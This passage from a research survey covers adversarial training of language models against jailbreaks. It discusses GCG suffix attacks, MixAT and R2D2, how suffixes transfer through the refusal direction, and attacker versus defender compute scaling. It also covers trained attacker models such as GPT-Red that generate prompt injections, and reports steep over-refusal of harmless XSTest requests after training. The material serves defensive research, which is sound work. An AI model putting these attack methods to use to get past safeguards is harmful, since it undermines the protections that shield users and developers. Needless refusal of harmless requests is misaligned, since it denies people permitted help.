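R2D2 cost the most and was the only method to stop every GCG attack, but it left the model open to rephrased requests. MixAT resisted a much wider range of attacks at about a seventeenth of the cost. Perturbing the rephrased requests worked better than training on rephrasings and perturbations separately. With separate training, at least one attack succeeded on 22.5% of requests.

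The last row shows that even limited use of GCG can take up most of the training time. Only 10% of the training examples used it, with 100 search steps instead of the usual 500, but training time on one H200 GPU rose from about two hours to 16. The combined success rate fell from 15.0% to 7.5%, a difference of three of the 40 test requests.

MixAT reduces usefulness more than the paper's claim of minimal loss suggests. MMLU scores hardly changed, but MT-Bench scores, scored here out of 100, fell from 61.4 to 54.3 for Zephyr, from 73.3 to 55.6 for Llama 3 8B and from 85.3 to 62.3 for Qwen2.5-14B. Llama 3 8B answered 98.0% of XSTest's harmless requests before training and 40.0% afterwards. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, fell from 98.8% to 47.2%. Three Zephyr runs that differed only in random seed answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4%, so a developer should train several versions and check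 each for excessive refusals.

### Do attacks transfer between language models?

A developer could avoid most of the search by generating attack strings on one model and reusing them on others, as PubDef does with image perturbations, but only if the strings also work on those models.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four models. Many suffixes also worked on requests other than the one used to create them, and some worked only on other requests. Transfer between models was uneven. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen suffixes did on Llama.

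Ball and colleagues looked for an explanation in the refusal direction $v$, the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. If $a$ is the activation for a request alone and $a_s$ the activation with a suffix, the suffix's push away from refusal is

$$\langle a,v\rangle-\langle a_s,v\rangle$$

Suffixes that shifted the model's activations more transferred more often, and requests that activated the refusal direction less were easier to attack. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most 4.8% of the variation in transfer, so a developer choosing attack strings for a training set can't rely on it to predict whether a string that works on one request will work on another.

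*MixAT* tests transferred attacks on defended models and finds that they greatly understate the models' vulnerability. GCG strings computed on three Zephyr models never succeeded against a MixAT-trained Llama 3 8B, but strings computed on that model itself succeeded 22.5% of the time. Against the undefended Llama 3 8B, the transferred strings succeeded 12.5% to 25.0% of the time, no better than the plain requests, which succeeded 25.0% of the time without any attack.

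Two other experiments bear on whether training on old or borrowed attacks protects against fresh ones. In one, Zephyr was trained only on rephrased requests, which don't depend on its weights. It resisted almost all new rephrasings, but 55.0% of GCG attacks succeeded. In the other, a version of MixAT trained on attacks computed once on the original model. Compared with training on current attacks, this about doubled the share of requests on which some attack succeeded, from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. Precomputed attacks still gave considerable protection. However, the outdated part was probably the embedding perturbations, because an outside model writes the rephrasings, so the experiment provides little evidence about outdated GCG strings.

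### Attacker compute against defender compute

A defence that resists today's attacks may fail once attackers can run longer searches. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation attackers and defenders need. They worked mostly with classifiers, such as spam filters, built from language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. In each round of adversarial training, they used the current model to create adversarial versions of 200 more examples, added these to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. Old attacks in the pool stay unchanged, whereas R2D2 keeps improving them.

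Five rounds of adversarial training reduced GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness but more total computation, because each pass requires more.

Attack success also rose steadily with the attacker's computation. Howe and colleagues plotted the computation needed for a 2% success rate against the computation spent on adversarial training. On logarithmic scales the trend is roughly a straight line, which corresponds to

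$$C_{\text{attack}}\propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}$$

with $s$ below 1 for every model size. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the adversarial training would raise the attacker's requirement by only 41%. An attacker who also doubled their computation would then succeed more often than before.

The balance shifted toward the defender as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that large enough models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. This extrapolates beyond the models they trained. The comparison also leaves out that the defender trains once, while the attacker needs compute for every attack. An attacker who needs only one success can use enough compute to beat a defence that would take too much compute to beat thousands of times. Generating training attacks with less compute could also help the defender, but Howe and colleagues used GCG and did not test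 embedding or latent attacks.

Training on suffixes from GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker suffix attack. Larger models resisted attacks placed near, but not at, the end of the prompt, but no model reliably resisted attacks placed at the start. Training only on suffixes may therefore leave models vulnerable to attacks elsewhere in the prompt, regardless of how much computation the training takes.

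Increasing a model's size is not a dependable substitute for adversarial training. Howe and colleagues found that larger classifiers were more robust on some tasks but not on others. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the computation needed to jailbreak Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and its results are consistent with that finding.

### Training a model to generate the attacks

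GCG starts a new search for every attack string. A developer can instead train an attacker model once and have it write as many attacks as needed. If training the attacker takes computation $C_{\text{train}}$ and each attack then takes $c_{\text{write}}$, the average over $n$ attacks is

$$\frac{C_{\text{train}}}{n}+c_{\text{write}}$$

This is less than the computation $c_{\text{search}}$ for a separate search when

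$$n>\frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{search}}-c_{\text{write}}}$$

A trained attacker therefore suits developers who need very many attacks or train several models on them.

Earlier projects such as AdvPrompter used a generator to build a fixed set of attacks for fine-tuning. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that these attacks don't adapt to the model as it changes. Precomputed attacks on images have the same weakness.

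Large developers now use automated attackers mainly to defend against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an AI agent will read. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini against such attacks and tests defences first with fixed attacks, then with adaptive ones.

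OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained with reinforcement learning, that looks for ways to hijack the company's browser agent before outside attackers find them. TechInformed reported that OpenAI released an adversarially trained model for the browser after the automated attacker found a new class of attacks. According to Fortune (2025), the company expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved and plans to keep finding and fixing new attacks quickly. Adversarial training then becomes a recurring task, so generating attacks with less computation saves computation in every round.

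OpenAI later trained a more general attacker, GPT-Red, which can break nearly all the models it attacks, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI used it to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that the public doesn't get access to its attack capabilities.

gmagazine gives a second-hand account of how GPT-Red learned to attack. The attacker and a varied group of defender models trained at the same time, with rewards for the attacker when an attack worked and for the defenders when they resisted it and completed their task. Training reportedly took about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. By the break-even formula, such a large $C_{\text{train}}$ makes sense only if the attacker produces a great many useful attacks or finds ones that a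 cheaper search would miss.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red also supplied attacks for the model's training, so this is weaker evidence of robustness than resistance to an independent attacker would be. For example, R2D2's resistance to GCG didn't extend to rephrased requests.
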